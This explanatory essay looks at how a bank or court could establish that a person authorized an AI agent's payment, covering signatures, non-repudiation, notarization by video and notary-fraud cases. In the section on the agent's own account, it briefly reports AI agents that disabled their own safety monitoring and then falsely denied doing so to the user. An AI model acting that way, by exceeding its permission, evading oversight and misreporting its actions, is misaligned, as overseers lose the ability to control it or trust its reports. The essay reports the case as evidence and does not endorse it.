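# Proving that a person authorized what an AI agent did

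## What has to be proved

An AI agent is an AI system that acts for a person, called its principal. It can search, write messages, fill in forms and, increasingly, spend money. A relying party is a bank, merchant, land registry or court that must decide whether to accept what the agent did. Usually nobody disputes the agent's actions, but when a principal later denies having agreed to a payment or contract, the relying party needs evidence of whether that person agreed. Most of the evidence it holds is about the software.

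Suppose Ana asks her agent to pay a roofer a deposit of no more than $5,000 by Friday. The agent sends $4,800. Later Ana tells her bank that she never agreed to the payment, and the roofer insists that she did.

The amount is under the limit, which makes it tempting to close the file. But that only helps if Ana set the limit, and her denial could mean several different things. The bank has five questions to answer:

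1. Which person was it? Somebody typed or spoke the instruction. That could have been Ana, or her son on her tablet, or a thief with her password.
2. Did that person take part at the time? Ana may have set up the agent months ago and had nothing to do with this payment.
3. What did the person see? A screen that reads "Pay deposit: $4,800" is a different offer from one that also names the roofer and warns that the deposit is non-refundable.
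4. Did the person understand it, and agree willingly? People approve things they have not read. They also approve things because someone is standing over them.
5. Did the act stay within what the person approved? A payment of $4,800 could still have gone to the wrong roofer, or have left the account on Saturday.

A lawyer would recognize part of this list. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) says that principals who want to escape liability for an agent's acts typically argue that the relationship of principal and agent never existed or that the agent went beyond its authority. Ana's "I never agreed" could be either argument. She might instead admit that she tapped the button but say that the screen misled her, or that the roofer was standing beside her when she did it.

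Suppose the bank now gathers the available evidence. The transfer record shows the amount, the receiving account and the time, but nothing about Ana. Her phone's log shows a face unlock that morning, so she was probably holding the phone, though she may have unlocked it for another reason. A saved image of the approval screen shows what the screen displayed, if nobody has altered it, but not who was looking at it. The bank can compare the payment with the chat message containing the words "no more than $5,000 by Friday", assuming Ana wrote that message. If she had gone to a notary, the notary could confirm who she was and that she signed willingly, but ordinarily wouldn't know what the agent did afterwards.

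All of these items can be genuine even if Ana is telling the truth. They start to prove authorization only when they are linked in a way that lets the bank tell that the same person unlocked the phone, saw that screen and approved that text.

### Authentication, authorization, consent and intent

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) defines two of the terms that people often confuse in such disputes. Authentication confirms an entity's identity, and authorization determines what that identity may do. Both are facts about a computer system that another computer system can check. Consent and intent are facts about a person. Consent is willing agreement to something the person knows about, and intent is what the person meant to bring about.

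Authentication, authorization, consent and intent can easily occur separately. When Ana logs in to her bank, the bank has authenticated her, but she hasn't authorized anything. If she once clicked through a set-up screen that lets the agent spend up to $10,000 a month, the software treats the deposit as authorized, but whether she consented to it depends on what that screen showed her. And if two roofers in town have similar names, Ana may have willingly agreed to pay one when she meant to pay the other.

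Technical proposals mostly deal with authentication and authorization. South and colleagues want third parties to be able to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific human user, and that the user has granted it the permissions it needs. Andrew Shikiar gives a similar list in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026): a verifiable identity for the agent, limits set by the human, and a way to trace each action to a person who can withdraw the authority. (Shikiar runs the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that promotes passkeys, and the article recommends building on them. Passkeys are signing keys unlocked by a fingerprint, face or PIN.) Neither list includes what Ana saw or whether she understood it. This is understandable, since a merchant's server can check a permission in milliseconds but has no way to check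 a state of mind. But a system could meet every requirement on both lists and still leave the bank unable to answer Ana.

Even the narrower problem is open. Shikiar says it is unresolved who stands behind an agent's transaction and how anyone would confirm it. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to bind agents' actions "back to human authorization". They plan to start with agents inside enterprises, where the organization can see and control more of the system, and might cover agents that serve individuals, like Ana's, later. The project's web page, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, has a summary of the comments and still lists the project as soliciting more.

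### Hashes, keys, signatures and credentials

Most schemes for recording a principal's approval rely on a digital signature, a string of bits that a computer calculates from a message and a secret number. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US federal standard, sets out the parts of a signature scheme.

A hash function condenses a message of any length into a short string, called a hash or message digest. Changing "$5,000" to "$5,001" in Ana's instruction produces a completely different digest. With a sound hash function, nobody has a practical way to find two messages with the same digest, so the digest can stand in for the message.

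A key pair consists of a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. The two are mathematically related, but knowing the public key should not let anyone work out the private one. Write *m* for the message and *H* for the hash function. Then

signature = Sign(private key, *H*(*m*))

Verify(public key, *H*(*m*), signature) = valid or invalid

Ana's phone would compute the digest of "pay the roofer's deposit, no more than $5,000, by Friday", sign the digest with her private key, and send the text and the signature to the bank. The bank would compute the digest of the text it received and check it against the signature using Ana's public key. If anyone had changed $5,000 to $8,000 in transit, the digests would differ and the check would fail.

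A password or other shared secret cannot prove to a third party that a person authorized an action. IEEE's *Non-repudiation* explains that when sender and recipient hold the same key, the recipient could have forged the message. If Ana and her bank shared a key, the bank could have forged her approval, and a judge could not tell from the message which of them had created it. With a key pair, the bank can check Ana's signature but cannot create one.

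A public key is only a number, so a credential is needed to connect it with Ana. A credential is a signed digital statement about a person, often tied to a key that the person controls. The issuer, such as a bank or a government office, checks who Ana is (identity proofing) and then signs a statement that this public key belongs to her. A merchant who has never met Ana can verify the issuer's signature on the credential and then Ana's signature on the instruction. The credential's reliability depends on the identity check. If an impostor convinced the issuer that she was Ana, every signature she makes with that key will verify as Ana's. South and colleagues allow for links of very different strength between a key and a person, from an ordinary email account to a more robust digital identity.

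### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature proves that someone or something used the private key on that exact text, but not that a person read the text, understood it, or was present. Ana's son can produce a signature with her phone, and her agent can produce one while she sleeps if she has given it access to the key.

Security engineers want a property called non-repudiation. One definition in NIST's glossary is protection against an individual "falsely denying" an action, such as approving information. The word "falsely" matters because a signature should hold Ana to the deposit if she approved it but not if her son did, and the signature is the same string of bits in both cases. Under NIST's signature standard, security depends on the secrecy of the private key, and conformance does not make a particular implementation secure. A December 2025 NIST draft on key management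 states that a private key supports non-repudiation only "when properly handled". The international standard, ISO's *Information security — Non-repudiation*, ties the property to a defined security policy and a legal environment, and notes that a dispute may also require a trusted time-stamp or evidence from a notary.

Designers have tried to encode the person's intention in the cryptography. Slaw's *The Myth of Non-Repudiation* (2012), a legal commentary, describes the "non-repudiation bit", an on-or-off setting in a widely used format for digital certificates. Turning it on was supposed to signify an intention to be bound by the signature. It is hard to see how it could, because such a certificate normally exists before the transaction. In Ana's case, the setting would have been on before she had heard of the roofer.

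*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes key-holder non-repudiation, which is proof that the holder of a key produced a signature, from intent non-repudiation, which is proof that a human understood and intended the specific effect. The first can be achieved reliably, but the second is an open problem that more cryptography will not solve. The paper names two ways to narrow the gap. One is to involve the human again for consequential actions, and the other is to use formal methods to prove mathematically that the final action necessarily falls within the original instruction. In Ana's case, a formal proof would establish whether a $4,800 payment was within her instruction, but not whether the instruction was hers. Asking her again on the day of the payment would produce evidence that she took part, and perhaps of what she saw.

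*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal entity for AI agents, the "A-corp", whose every act would carry a signature. It argues that outside observers could check the signature to verify that a wire transfer was authorized. Investigators could trace the signing key through the chain of delegation to the A-corp and its human principal. This seems right for finding someone to hold liable, because the law can treat use of the key as authorization. But such a rule does not help a bank that wants to know whether Ana knowingly agreed.

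The mathematics can also fail. On December 5, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI reported in a joint statement that researchers at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The statement does not name any algorithm, and it exempts NIST's newer post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics.

### One act or a standing permission

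Ana gave her agent a standing permission when she set a spending limit and a deadline and let it decide the rest. If the agent had come back on Thursday with the exact sum and the roofer's name, and Ana had said yes, she would have approved one act.

The bank has to look for different things in each case. Under a standing permission, there may be no trace of Ana on the day of the payment, and none is needed. The bank has to establish who took part and what they saw when she gave the instruction. Her statement that she never agreed to $4,800 might be literally true but not help her much, because she agreed to anything up to $5,000.

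*Agent Authenticator* (2026), a design for giving agents hardware-bound keys, records the two separately. The agent has a mandate, which is a signed statement of what it may do. Each time the agent acts, it signs a record with two flags, one indicating that it is acting within its mandate and the other that a human approved this specific action. When the human-approval flag is on, the record must also carry the approver's own signature over a hash of the action data, so a relying party does not have to rely on the agent's claim. The mandate can also list actions that need fresh approval. For example, Ana could have allowed small purchases without it but required it for anything over $500.

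Standing permissions leave more room for honest misunderstanding. An agent has to form its own intentions from a recorded mandate, and *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) points out that the agent may understand something different from what the principal meant, which then affects its later behavior. Perhaps Ana meant that the agent should pay only once the roofer had sent a written contract, a condition she would not have needed to spell out to a neighbor doing her a favor. By paying earlier, the agent could have done something she never wanted while staying within every recorded limit.

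### The agent's own account

If the bank asks the agent what Ana told it, the answer may be wrong. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the company's internal safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). One of the agents then falsely told its user that it had not removed the monitor.

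An agent that misread Ana's instruction will report the misreading as her instruction, and may show no sign of doubt. Having the agent sign its reports does not fix this. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which describes an identity layer for agents in China, separates the link between an action and an agent, established by the agent's signature, from the link between that agent and a person, established by credentials. If both links held in Ana's case, the bank would know that her agent paid the roofer but still not know whether she had asked it to.

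The logs of the operator, the company that builds and runs the agent, are not much better as evidence either. In *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, a work in progress, Nelson (2026) observes that a user's authorization today is usually a chat message, a ticked box or a terms-of-service agreement. If the agent then does something the user did not authorize, Nelson argues, the only record is the operator's account, which nobody else can verify. Nelson, whose company offers a service built on the proposed remedy, overstates the point a little, since an unsigned chat log is still evidence. But the operator keeps that log and may have to pay if Ana is right. Under the proposal, Ana would sign the limits with her own key before the agent started work, and the signed record would go into a log that nobody can alter undetected. The bank would no longer have to rely on the operator's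 word about what the limits were, but it would still have to find out what Ana had read before she signed.

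## How a notary attests a signature, in person and by video

A state commissions a notary public to perform certain formal acts, mostly involving signatures, and to certify that they took place. In a dispute like Ana's, a notary would be a useful witness, as an outsider who had met her, checked her identity and had nothing to gain from the outcome.

Suppose that before the agent started work, Ana had written "My agent may pay the roofer's deposit, no more than $5,000, by Friday" on paper and taken it to a notary. In the United States, each state has its own notary law, so what happened next would depend on where she lives. Many states have based theirs on the Uniform Law Commission's *Revised Uniform Law on Notarial Acts* (2018), a model text with official comments. The commission drafts laws for state legislatures, which may change them before adopting them, and it brackets details it expects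 to vary.

### An acknowledgment in person

The usual notarial act for a page like Ana's is an acknowledgment. Under the uniform law, this means that an individual declares before a notary or another authorized officer, such as a judge, that she signed the record "for the purpose stated in the record".

Ana has to appear in person. She can't send a friend with the signed page or phone the notary instead. According to the comments, her presence lets the notary identify her and judge whether she is competent and signing knowingly and voluntarily. It is also good evidence that she took part, but she doesn't have to sign in front of the notary. She may bring a page she signed at home, provided she tells the notary that the signature is hers. The notary can therefore vouch for the day she acknowledged the signature, which may not be the day she signed. If the bank wanted someone to watch her sign,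 it would need a different notarial act, the witnessing of a signature.

The notary then has to establish Ana's identity. Past dealings with her are sufficient if they make the notary reasonably certain who she is. Otherwise she can show a passport, a driver's license or a government identity card, which may have expired up to three years earlier (one of the bracketed details). According to the comments, an expired license no longer lets her drive but still identifies her. Other government identification, such as a military card, is acceptable if it has her photograph or signature and satisfies the notary. If she has no identification, a credible witness can swear to her identity, but the notary must know the witness personally or check the witness's own passport, license or identity card.

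These rules don't require a database or a machine. The notary looks at the card and at Ana, and may ask for more identification if the photograph is old or the card is damaged. Some states have begun to rely less on the notary already knowing the signer. In July 2026 Virginia stopped accepting personal knowledge as identification, according to the Pennsylvania Association of Notaries' *July 1 2026 Bill Tracking Report* (2026).

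Ana then declares to the notary that the signature is hers and that she signed for the purpose the page states. Traditional certificates often add that the signer did so as a "free act and deed". The uniform law's definition doesn't include those words, but the notary may refuse to proceed if not satisfied that Ana is competent or that her signature is "knowingly and voluntarily made". For example, the notary could refuse if the roofer had come along and was answering every question for her.

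The word "may" is important because the section imposes no duty to determine whether a signer is competent or willing, as the Uniform Law Commission explains in its comments. A notary who never considered Ana's state of mind would have broken no rule in that section. Under this text, a notarized signature shows only that someone who was well placed to notice trouble went ahead, though people tend to treat it as proof that the signer acted freely. Two New York bills would require the notary to go through a set exchange with the owner when a home changes hands. One of the bills describes the exchange as a test of whether the owner understands the conveyance. Neither bill had left committee by July 1, 2026, according to the Pennsylvania Association of Notaries' list.

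If the notary is satisfied, they sign and date a certificate that also gives the place, their title of office and the date their commission expires. The certificate must be part of Ana's page or securely attached to it, which ties the notary's statement to a particular text. The notary must complete the certificate at the time of the act and may not sign it before the act is done. By signing, the notary certifies compliance with three sections of the law, which cover the notary's authority and conflicts of interest, the signer's identity and signature, and personal appearance. The notary does not certify compliance with the section on competence and willingness.

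The conflict-of-interest rule would bar the roofer from notarizing the page himself, even if he held a commission, because he would benefit directly from it. A court could set aside an acknowledgment taken in breach of this rule. If nobody raises such a problem, the notary's signature and title on the certificate are prima facie evidence, which means that, until someone proves otherwise, a court accepts that the signature is genuine and that the notary holds that office.

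On a paper document, the notary also applies an official stamp, the modern form of the seal. It shows the bank that a commissioned notary claims to have acted. Anyone who copied or stole the stamp could make the same mark, so the uniform law makes the notary responsible for keeping the stamping device secure.

The last item is the journal, the notary's own log of notarial acts. The bank can check the certificate against this log, which Ana and the roofer never had in their possession. The uniform law lets each state decide whether to require a journal. State officials and notary associations pressed for a requirement, while others argued that it was too great a burden. Several states adopted stricter rules in 2026. Utah now requires a journal under a law that took effect on May 6, according to the State of Utah's *New Notary Application Live* (2026), although lawyers are exempt from parts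 of it. Virginia tells notaries to keep records of their paper notarizations for five years. According to a summary by the Pennsylvania Association of Notaries, an Arizona law signed in April calls for the party's right thumbprint in the journal. A thumbprint would be especially useful to the bank because it could settle whether Ana or an impostor was in the room, even if the notary remembers neither.

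### What the certificate leaves out

An acknowledgment is easy to confuse with a sworn statement (a "verification on oath or affirmation" in the uniform law, often called an affidavit). The notary checks identity and signature the same way for both. In an acknowledgment, Ana declares that she signed the page, whereas in a sworn statement she declares on oath that its contents are true and risks prosecution if she is lying.

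An acknowledgment suits Ana's instruction to the agent, because an instruction is neither true nor false. A sworn statement would suit her later denial. If the bank asked her to put "I never agreed to this payment" in an affidavit, she would have to think harder about saying it. But the notary would certify only that she swore to it. Notaries do not investigate the contents of a document in either case, so a valid certificate can be attached to a document that contains false statements.

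The certificate also doesn't establish that Ana understood the page. To take an acknowledgment, the notary has to determine who she is and that the signature is hers, but the law doesn't require either of them to read the text. If Ana asks whether "pay the deposit" would allow a non-refundable one, she is asking a legal question, and the uniform law forbids notaries public to give legal advice or draft legal records. An ordinary notary who notices that Ana is confused can send her away but isn't allowed to clear up the confusion.

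In much of continental Europe and Latin America, a notary does that. The civil-law notary is a legally trained official who drafts the document or goes through it with the parties, and advises them impartially. German law, for example, requires notarization for a contract to sell land. The notary has to find out what the parties want, clarify the facts and explain the legal consequences. The notary then reads the document aloud, and the parties approve and sign it. Courts in civil-law systems give the resulting document, often called an authentic act, much more weight than a private paper.

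Such a notary would probably have asked Ana whether the agent could pay before she had a written contract from the roofer. She might well have said no, and the document would then have included the condition she forgot to mention. This process gives far better evidence of what she was shown and understood than an American acknowledgment can. It still doesn't prove that she understood, since people can sit through a reading without following it. It also takes much more of a trained lawyer's time, which is reasonable when someone is buying a house but far too much for a roofer's deposit.

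### The same act by video

In remote online notarization, the signer and the notary meet by live audio and video and sign electronically. A comment in the uniform law says that appearing by video, even live, does not count as personal appearance because it gives the notary too little opportunity to identify and assess the signer, but a later section allows it. The comment is evidently left over from before that section was added. The Uniform Law Commission's *Revised Uniform Law on Notarial Acts (2021)* (2021), a summary of a later edition, dates the revised law to 2010, and the commission added the remote section in 2018 after concluding that the technology had become good enough.

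Suppose Ana uses a remote service instead of visiting an office. She uploads her page, and the service tries to verify her identity before the notary joins. If the notary already knows her, or a credible witness will swear to her identity, the uniform law requires no other proof of it. Otherwise, it requires at least two different types of identity proofing, meaning checks an outside company makes against public or private data. The two common types are credential analysis and knowledge-based authentication.

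Credential analysis is a remote inspection of an identity card. Ana photographs the front and back of her driver's license. Software examines the card's layout and security features, and typically checks whether the barcode data matches the printed text. Some services can also compare the details with the issuing agency's records. A pass suggests that the license is genuine, though a very good fake could also pass. A pass does not show that the person holding the license is Ana, because her son could photograph the same license.

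Knowledge-based authentication is a quiz. A data company draws questions from Ana's credit and public records, such as which of five streets she once lived on or which bank financed her car. Take a quiz with five questions, five answers to each and a pass mark of four. Someone guessing at random would pass with probability

5 × (0.2)⁴ × 0.8 + (0.2)⁵ ≈ 0.0067

or about once in 150 attempts. That sounds reassuring until one asks who else might know the answers. Her son would know the streets, and a thief could buy the rest.

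Notarize (2023), a company that sells remote notarization, makes the same complaint. It says that data breaches have put much of the information behind the questions on the internet, that state laws requiring the quiz are "likely already technologically obsolete", and that federal identity guidelines already discount the method. The company was lobbying for looser rules at the time, but its criticism is more believable because it described the method as typical of its own industry. The Uniform Law Commission was more optimistic in 2018. Its comments said that remote checks give certainty comparable to or better than that of a face-to-face notarization, but cited no study. This may be true of credential analysis, since software can check features of a license that most notaries would miss, but it is hard to believe of the quiz.

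Both checks are meant to establish who the signer is, but somebody else could pass them, so the notary has to use the live video to catch an impostor. The notary and Ana must be able to see and hear each other in real time, so a recorded message does not count. The notary compares the face on the screen with the photograph on the license, talks to Ana and decides whether to rely on the results of the earlier checks. Notarize also expects the notary to look for signs of duress or incapacity. The conversation is therefore evidence that Ana took part and, to a lesser extent, that she was willing. But the notary sees only what is in front of the camera and can't tell whether the roofer is standing behind the laptop.

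The notary must also be reasonably able to confirm that the notary and Ana are dealing with the same document. In an office this is obvious, because there is only one paper on the desk. Online, the notary might display the page and ask Ana whether it is hers, or read some of it to her. This part of the session bears most directly on what Ana saw, and the recording can preserve it.

Ana then signs electronically. An electronic signature is any "electronic symbol, sound, or process" that an individual attaches to or associates with a record, intending to sign it. A typed name or a click can qualify. The definition sets no security standard, and whether someone actually signed with that intention is a question of fact in each case. The bank could therefore learn very little about Ana from a click alone, and the click's value comes from the session in which she makes it.

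After the notary adds a signature and certificate, the service seals the file. The uniform law requires tamper-evident technology for electronic records but does not prescribe a method. Typically the software adds a digital signature covering the finished document. If the roofer then altered the $5,000 limit, that digital signature would no longer verify. The seal can't prevent such a change, but it lets the bank confirm that its copy matches the document from the session.

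Finally, the uniform law requires an audio-visual recording of the notarial act and suggests keeping it for at least ten years, either with the notary or in a repository. In Ana's dispute, this recording would be the most valuable evidence from a remote notarization. An in-person acknowledgment leaves a certificate and perhaps a journal entry, and the notary has probably forgotten her. After a remote session, the bank could watch the woman who claimed to be Ana hold up a license, look at the page and say that she had signed it. The recording need not cover anything outside the notarial act, such as a phone call in which the roofer told her what to say.

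The certificate must also state that the notary used communication technology, so a land registry can see whether the signer appeared in person or by video. If the signer is abroad, the document must have a connection with the United States, and the country she is in must not prohibit signing it.

### Where the law stands in late 2026

Virginia was the first state to let notaries work by video, under a law that took effect in 2012. Most other states followed because of the pandemic. It is hard to say how many states allow it now.

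Remote online notarization appears to be authorized by a law in force in 48 states and the District of Columbia, by a law not yet in effect in California, and by no law in Georgia. This tally is inferred from an inconsistent sentence in the National Notary Association's *July 2026 Notary news from around the country* (2026). It said that 49 other states and the District of Columbia allowed remote online notarization "in some form" and that Georgia would join them if its bill passed, but it also called California the only state without permanent authorization. Forty-nine states other than Georgia must include California, and Georgia would also lack authorization until its bill passed. The count makes sense only if it includes California's statute, which has been enacted but does not take effect until January 1, 2030.

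Even 48 is a generous count, because "in some form" covers states with quite different rules. At least one of them, Alabama, still requires the notary to sign in ink. California is preparing for remote notarization. A 2026 bill, AB 1977, would require remote notarization platforms to register with the state each year, at $5,000 for the first application and $1,000 for a renewal. As of mid-June, the bill had passed the Assembly and was awaiting a final reading in the Senate.

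Georgia's Senate Bill 8 has probably failed, although the Pennsylvania Association of Notaries treated it as pending in its July 1 report. The bill would require multi-factor identity checks, a $2,000 surety bond and recordings kept for ten years. The House passed its version on March 27, 2026 and sent it back to the Senate for agreement. The report lists no action after that date, and the legislature adjourned on April 2. Bills left unpassed cannot carry over into 2027, according to the Judicial Council of Georgia's *Summary of Enacted Legislation* (2026). Unless the Senate agreed in those last few days and the report missed it, supporters will have to introduce a new bill.

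A proposed federal law, the SECURE Notarization Act, could make most of this counting unnecessary. It would authorize every notary in the country to work remotely, require states to recognize one another's remote notarizations, and set minimum standards, including tamper-evident technology and multi-factor authentication. *Warner, Cramer Reintroduce Bipartisan Bill to Authorize Remote Online Notarizations Nationwide* (2025), from Senator Mark Warner's office, lists support from the trade associations of title insurers, mortgage bankers, real estate agents and life insurers. Despite this support, LegiScan's *Legislative Research* showed in June 2026 no further action on the Senate bill since it went to the Judiciary Committee on May 1, 2025. The House version was also in committee. Both bills will lapse if they don't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027.

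Louisiana's difficulty is different because its law comes partly from the civil-law tradition. Its authentic act requires a notary and two witnesses, and courts treat the result as full proof of the agreement between the parties. Louisiana already has a remote notarization statute, but in the spring the Louisiana Legislature's *SCR35* (2026) asked the state's law institute to study whether people should be able to execute authentic acts that way, and to propose legislation. The resolution passed the Senate 32 to 0 and the House 93 to 0, but does not itself change the law. The caution is understandable, because a mistake about who was on the screen is much harder to undo when the document is nearly impossible to challenge in court.

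Alabama notaries can apparently still notarize a deed by video, although summaries of two 2026 bills suggest otherwise. The bills, SB 292 and HB 426, were meant to fight title fraud, in which someone sells or mortgages a property that belongs to another person. The descriptions of both include a plan "to prohibit remote notarization of deeds for certain transactions", and the Pennsylvania Association of Notaries repeats those words in its list. SB 292 became law on April 16 and took effect on October 1. The phrase remains in the title of the Alabama Legislature's *Alabama Property Protection Act of 2026* (2026), but nothing in the body of the act carries it out, and a title does not ordinarily prohibit anything on its own. The act excludes only absentee ballot papers and other voting-related documents from remote notarization. The notary provisions of the Alabama Legislature's *HB426*, the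 companion bill, contained no ban on remote notarization of deeds even when the bill was introduced.

The act made the video session stricter. Unless the notary knows Ana personally, she would have to present two forms of government identification, and the notary would have to check her identity against public or private data. She would also have to be in the United States. The notary must verify that she does not appear to be incompetent, under duress or "lacking in understanding of the nature and consequences of the transaction", and must refuse if there are reasonable grounds to think that she is. The notary must also refuse on learning that the connection is not secure or that her image appears to be artificially generated. The notary keeps the recording for seven years, and it must include a clear image of Ana signing.

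These rules come closer than the uniform law to requiring a check that the signer understood and agreed. But the notary still has to judge this from how the signer seems over a video link, and the act provides no test for spotting a generated image. An Alabama notary who suspects that Ana is being coerced has to stop if they meet by video, but if they meet in person the notary may refuse and doesn't have to. The National Notary Association's *AL Senate Bill 292* (2026) objects that both notaries should face the same standard, and it is hard to see why they shouldn't, since a frightened signer needs the same protection in an office.

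### Could a notary attest what an agent does?

Notarizing Ana's grant of authority to the agent is easier than notarizing what the agent later does with it. Ana can appear before the notary, show a license and acknowledge her signature, and the notary doesn't need to know anything about AI. If the bank later asked who set the $5,000 limit, it would have a page with the limit on it and an outsider's certificate that Ana had acknowledged the signature as hers.

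The bank would still have to connect the page with the software that made the payment, because "my agent" could mean any program. Ana could include the agent's public key, or a hash of it, in the text before she signs, and the bank could then check whether the key she named signed the payment request. But the notary would not have verified that the key belonged to the right agent, so the notary would not catch a mistake or a trick at that point. The certificate also describes a single day, so if Ana withdrew the authority on Wednesday, the page would look the same on Thursday. The law of agency, not the notary's certificate, determines whether a court would treat software as able to hold authority.

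A company that runs agents might want to offer notarization at sign-up, using notaries on its own staff. The conflict-of-interest rule would not necessarily prevent this because, according to the Uniform Law Commission's comments, a notary's salary from an employer is not a direct interest in the documents, even if the notary works on them all day. But a bank might reasonably give more weight to a notary whose employer had no stake in the dispute.

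The agent's later acts are much harder to attest, because the agent cannot appear before a notary. The uniform law requires the "individual" who signs or makes a statement to appear. The comments explain that the drafters chose "individual" where they meant a human being, since "person" includes companies and other legal entities. States that adopt the text keep the word, as in the definition of acknowledgment in the Maine Legislature's *Revised Uniform Law on Notarial Acts* (2023).

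An AI agent has no passport, and a notary has no way to judge whether it is competent or under duress. It could join a video call behind a generated face, but in Alabama that face alone would require the notary to refuse. An electronic signature also has to come from an individual who intends to sign, so the agent's use of a key would not qualify by itself.

A company cannot appear before a notary either, so the law has long let a human officer sign on its behalf and declare to the notary that he or she has the authority to do so. Someone who holds a power of attorney can use the same form. The representative who appears before the notary is always human, whether they represent a person or a legal entity. An AI agent acting for Ana reverses this arrangement, because software is representing a human.

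The existing rule closest to what an AI agent would need covers people who are physically unable to sign. Such a person may direct someone else to write the signature, and the notary notes on the document who wrote it and at whose direction. The comments describe this as, in effect, appointing an agent to sign. The helper must be an individual, and a busy principal who would rather not sign does not count as physically unable. A legislature could write a similar rule for software, with the principal present to give the direction, but that would save Ana only the effort of writing her name.

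Notarized documents can provide some evidence about an agent's act, even though the agent can't appear before a notary. An engineer at the company that runs the agent could swear an affidavit about what the logs show. The bank could then question a human witness, though one who knows only what the logs contain. A notary could also certify that a printout is an accurate copy of an electronic record, such as the agent's payment log. This would settle whether someone had doctored the printout, but not whether the log was correct.

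The remaining possibility is for Ana to appear before the notary each time. She could let the agent find a buyer for her house, negotiate the price and prepare the deed, then read the deed and acknowledge it herself. The notary would be attesting her own act on the final text, so nobody would have to infer her approval from an instruction she gave months earlier. The extra appointment is reasonable for a sale that happens once in a decade, but for a roofer's deposit it would take longer than making the payment herself. An agent that buys groceries or renews subscriptions would be useless if she had to appear for every transaction.

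According to the Pennsylvania Association of Notaries, a Utah law has let counties accept some digitally authenticated records in place of notarized ones since May 2026, under standards and an approval process set by the law. If a digital check replaces the meeting with a notary, nobody in the process can notice that a signer like Ana looks frightened.

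## The fraud record of notarization

A notarized page can fail as evidence in four ways, and the finished certificate can look the same in each. Someone may have forged the seal without any notary being involved. An impostor may have fooled an honest notary. The notary may have been careless or taken part in the fraud. Or the right person may have signed in front of a competent notary while deceived, frightened or too ill to understand the document.

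Most of the known cases involve land, vehicles or loans secured on property, because these transactions usually need a notary and the assets are worth stealing. Several of the cases are still only allegations.

### Forged seals

In June 2026, a Utah car dealer faced 15 felony charges in Wyoming over forged vehicle-title documents. *Car Dealer Faces 15 Felonies In Alleged $2 Million Resale* (Fedore, 2026) describes the case using a state investigator's affidavit. The dealer had bought 15 cars damaged by a hailstorm in August 2025, many of them sold for parts and without a title. He then allegedly applied to Laramie County for duplicate titles, claiming that the owners had lost the originals. The applications carried owners' signatures and notaries' stamps. One owner had died nearly three weeks before the storm, and her application was dated almost eight months after her death.

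Several notaries told the investigator that neither the stamps nor the signatures were theirs. The dealer reportedly said that he had paid about $150 per application to a company he found on Facebook, but he could not show that the company was legitimate or that he had paid it. (The $2 million in the headline is roughly the value of all 292 vehicles he bought at auction in a year. It is not a loss figure.)

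Each of these applications had a name, a signature and a stamp in the right places. Employees in the county clerk's office became suspicious only because more than a dozen similar applications arrived. The investigator could then expose the stamps simply by asking the notaries named on them.

A forger can copy a notary's seal without making a stamp. The National Notary Association (2025) describes a case in which someone copied a seal from a genuine acknowledgment onto a fraudulent deed, which transferred a property without its owners' consent. The claim settled for $20,000. The National Notary Association's *Refinance Fraud* describes another notary who was accused of notarizing a deed for a signer she had never met. The seal on the deed was forged and did not match hers. She cleared her name, but her insurer paid $14,000 in legal fees.

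The largest recent case is harder to classify. On March 19, 2026, federal agents arrested 11 people over loans taken out against houses in and around Los Angeles. According to the IRS's *Two foreign nationals among 11 arrested on charges they used stolen identities* (2026), prosecutors allege that the group stole elderly owners' identities, made counterfeit identification, fabricated bank statements, doctors' notes and death certificates, and borrowed from private lenders in the owners' names. The intended loss was about $17.4 million and the actual loss about $6 million. The police investigation began with a single $5.7 million loan, according to the LAPD's *Operation Hard Money Results in 11 Arrests in Mortgage Fraud Case* (2026). The victims were all over 70 and owned several properties outright, so those properties had no existing lender to notice a new loan.

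The National Notary Association reports that this group used forged notary seals. The IRS alleges only that four of the defendants caused the closing documents "to be fraudulently notarized and signed by individuals representing the victims". That wording would also fit impostors who fooled a real notary, or a notary who took a bribe. Until the evidence comes out in court, it seems best to call this a probable case of forged seals.

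In most of these cases, the person who relied on the notary's certificate has the most to lose if it is false. Joseph Singer, a property scholar at Harvard, notes that the Massachusetts Land Court affirmed in 2018 the longstanding rule that a forged deed has no effect. The true owner can therefore recover the house, though perhaps only after a lawsuit, and anyone who paid or lent money in reliance on the certificate must try to recover it from the forger or an insurer. In another Massachusetts case, according to the Massachusetts Real Estate Law Blog, a man used forged deeds, fake notary stamps and driver's licenses to sell other people's homes to investors, and by some accounts took more than $2 million.

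### Impostors and careless notaries

*Fang v. Nexus Development Holdings* was the first lawsuit over a remote online notarization, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *RON technology does not replace notarial duties* (2022). Mohan Fang owned real estate in King County, Washington. Fang alleges that while she was abroad, a woman impersonated her, sold the property privately and signed the deed in a video session with a notary commissioned in Virginia. Fang sued the notary, the notary's employer and the title company for negligence, and sued the buyer and others on other grounds.

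According to Fang's complaint, the notary asked the impostor to hold her license up to the camera, but the picture was too unclear to read. Fang alleges that the notary never asked to see the back and didn't listen to what the woman said, which "clearly reflects that she is an imposter". Fang doesn't say in the complaint whether the impostor took or passed a license scan or a quiz about her personal history. Virginia law required some such confirmation unless the notary knew the signer or a witness vouched for her. The case shows that a remote session can fail, but it is unclear which check failed.

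DLA Piper infers that these details came from the recording. A visit to an office would not have produced one. On January 6, 2022, a judgment returned the title to Fang, and the firm thinks the recording probably helped with that too. The court set the remaining claims, including negligence, for trial that November. Their outcome does not appear to be public.

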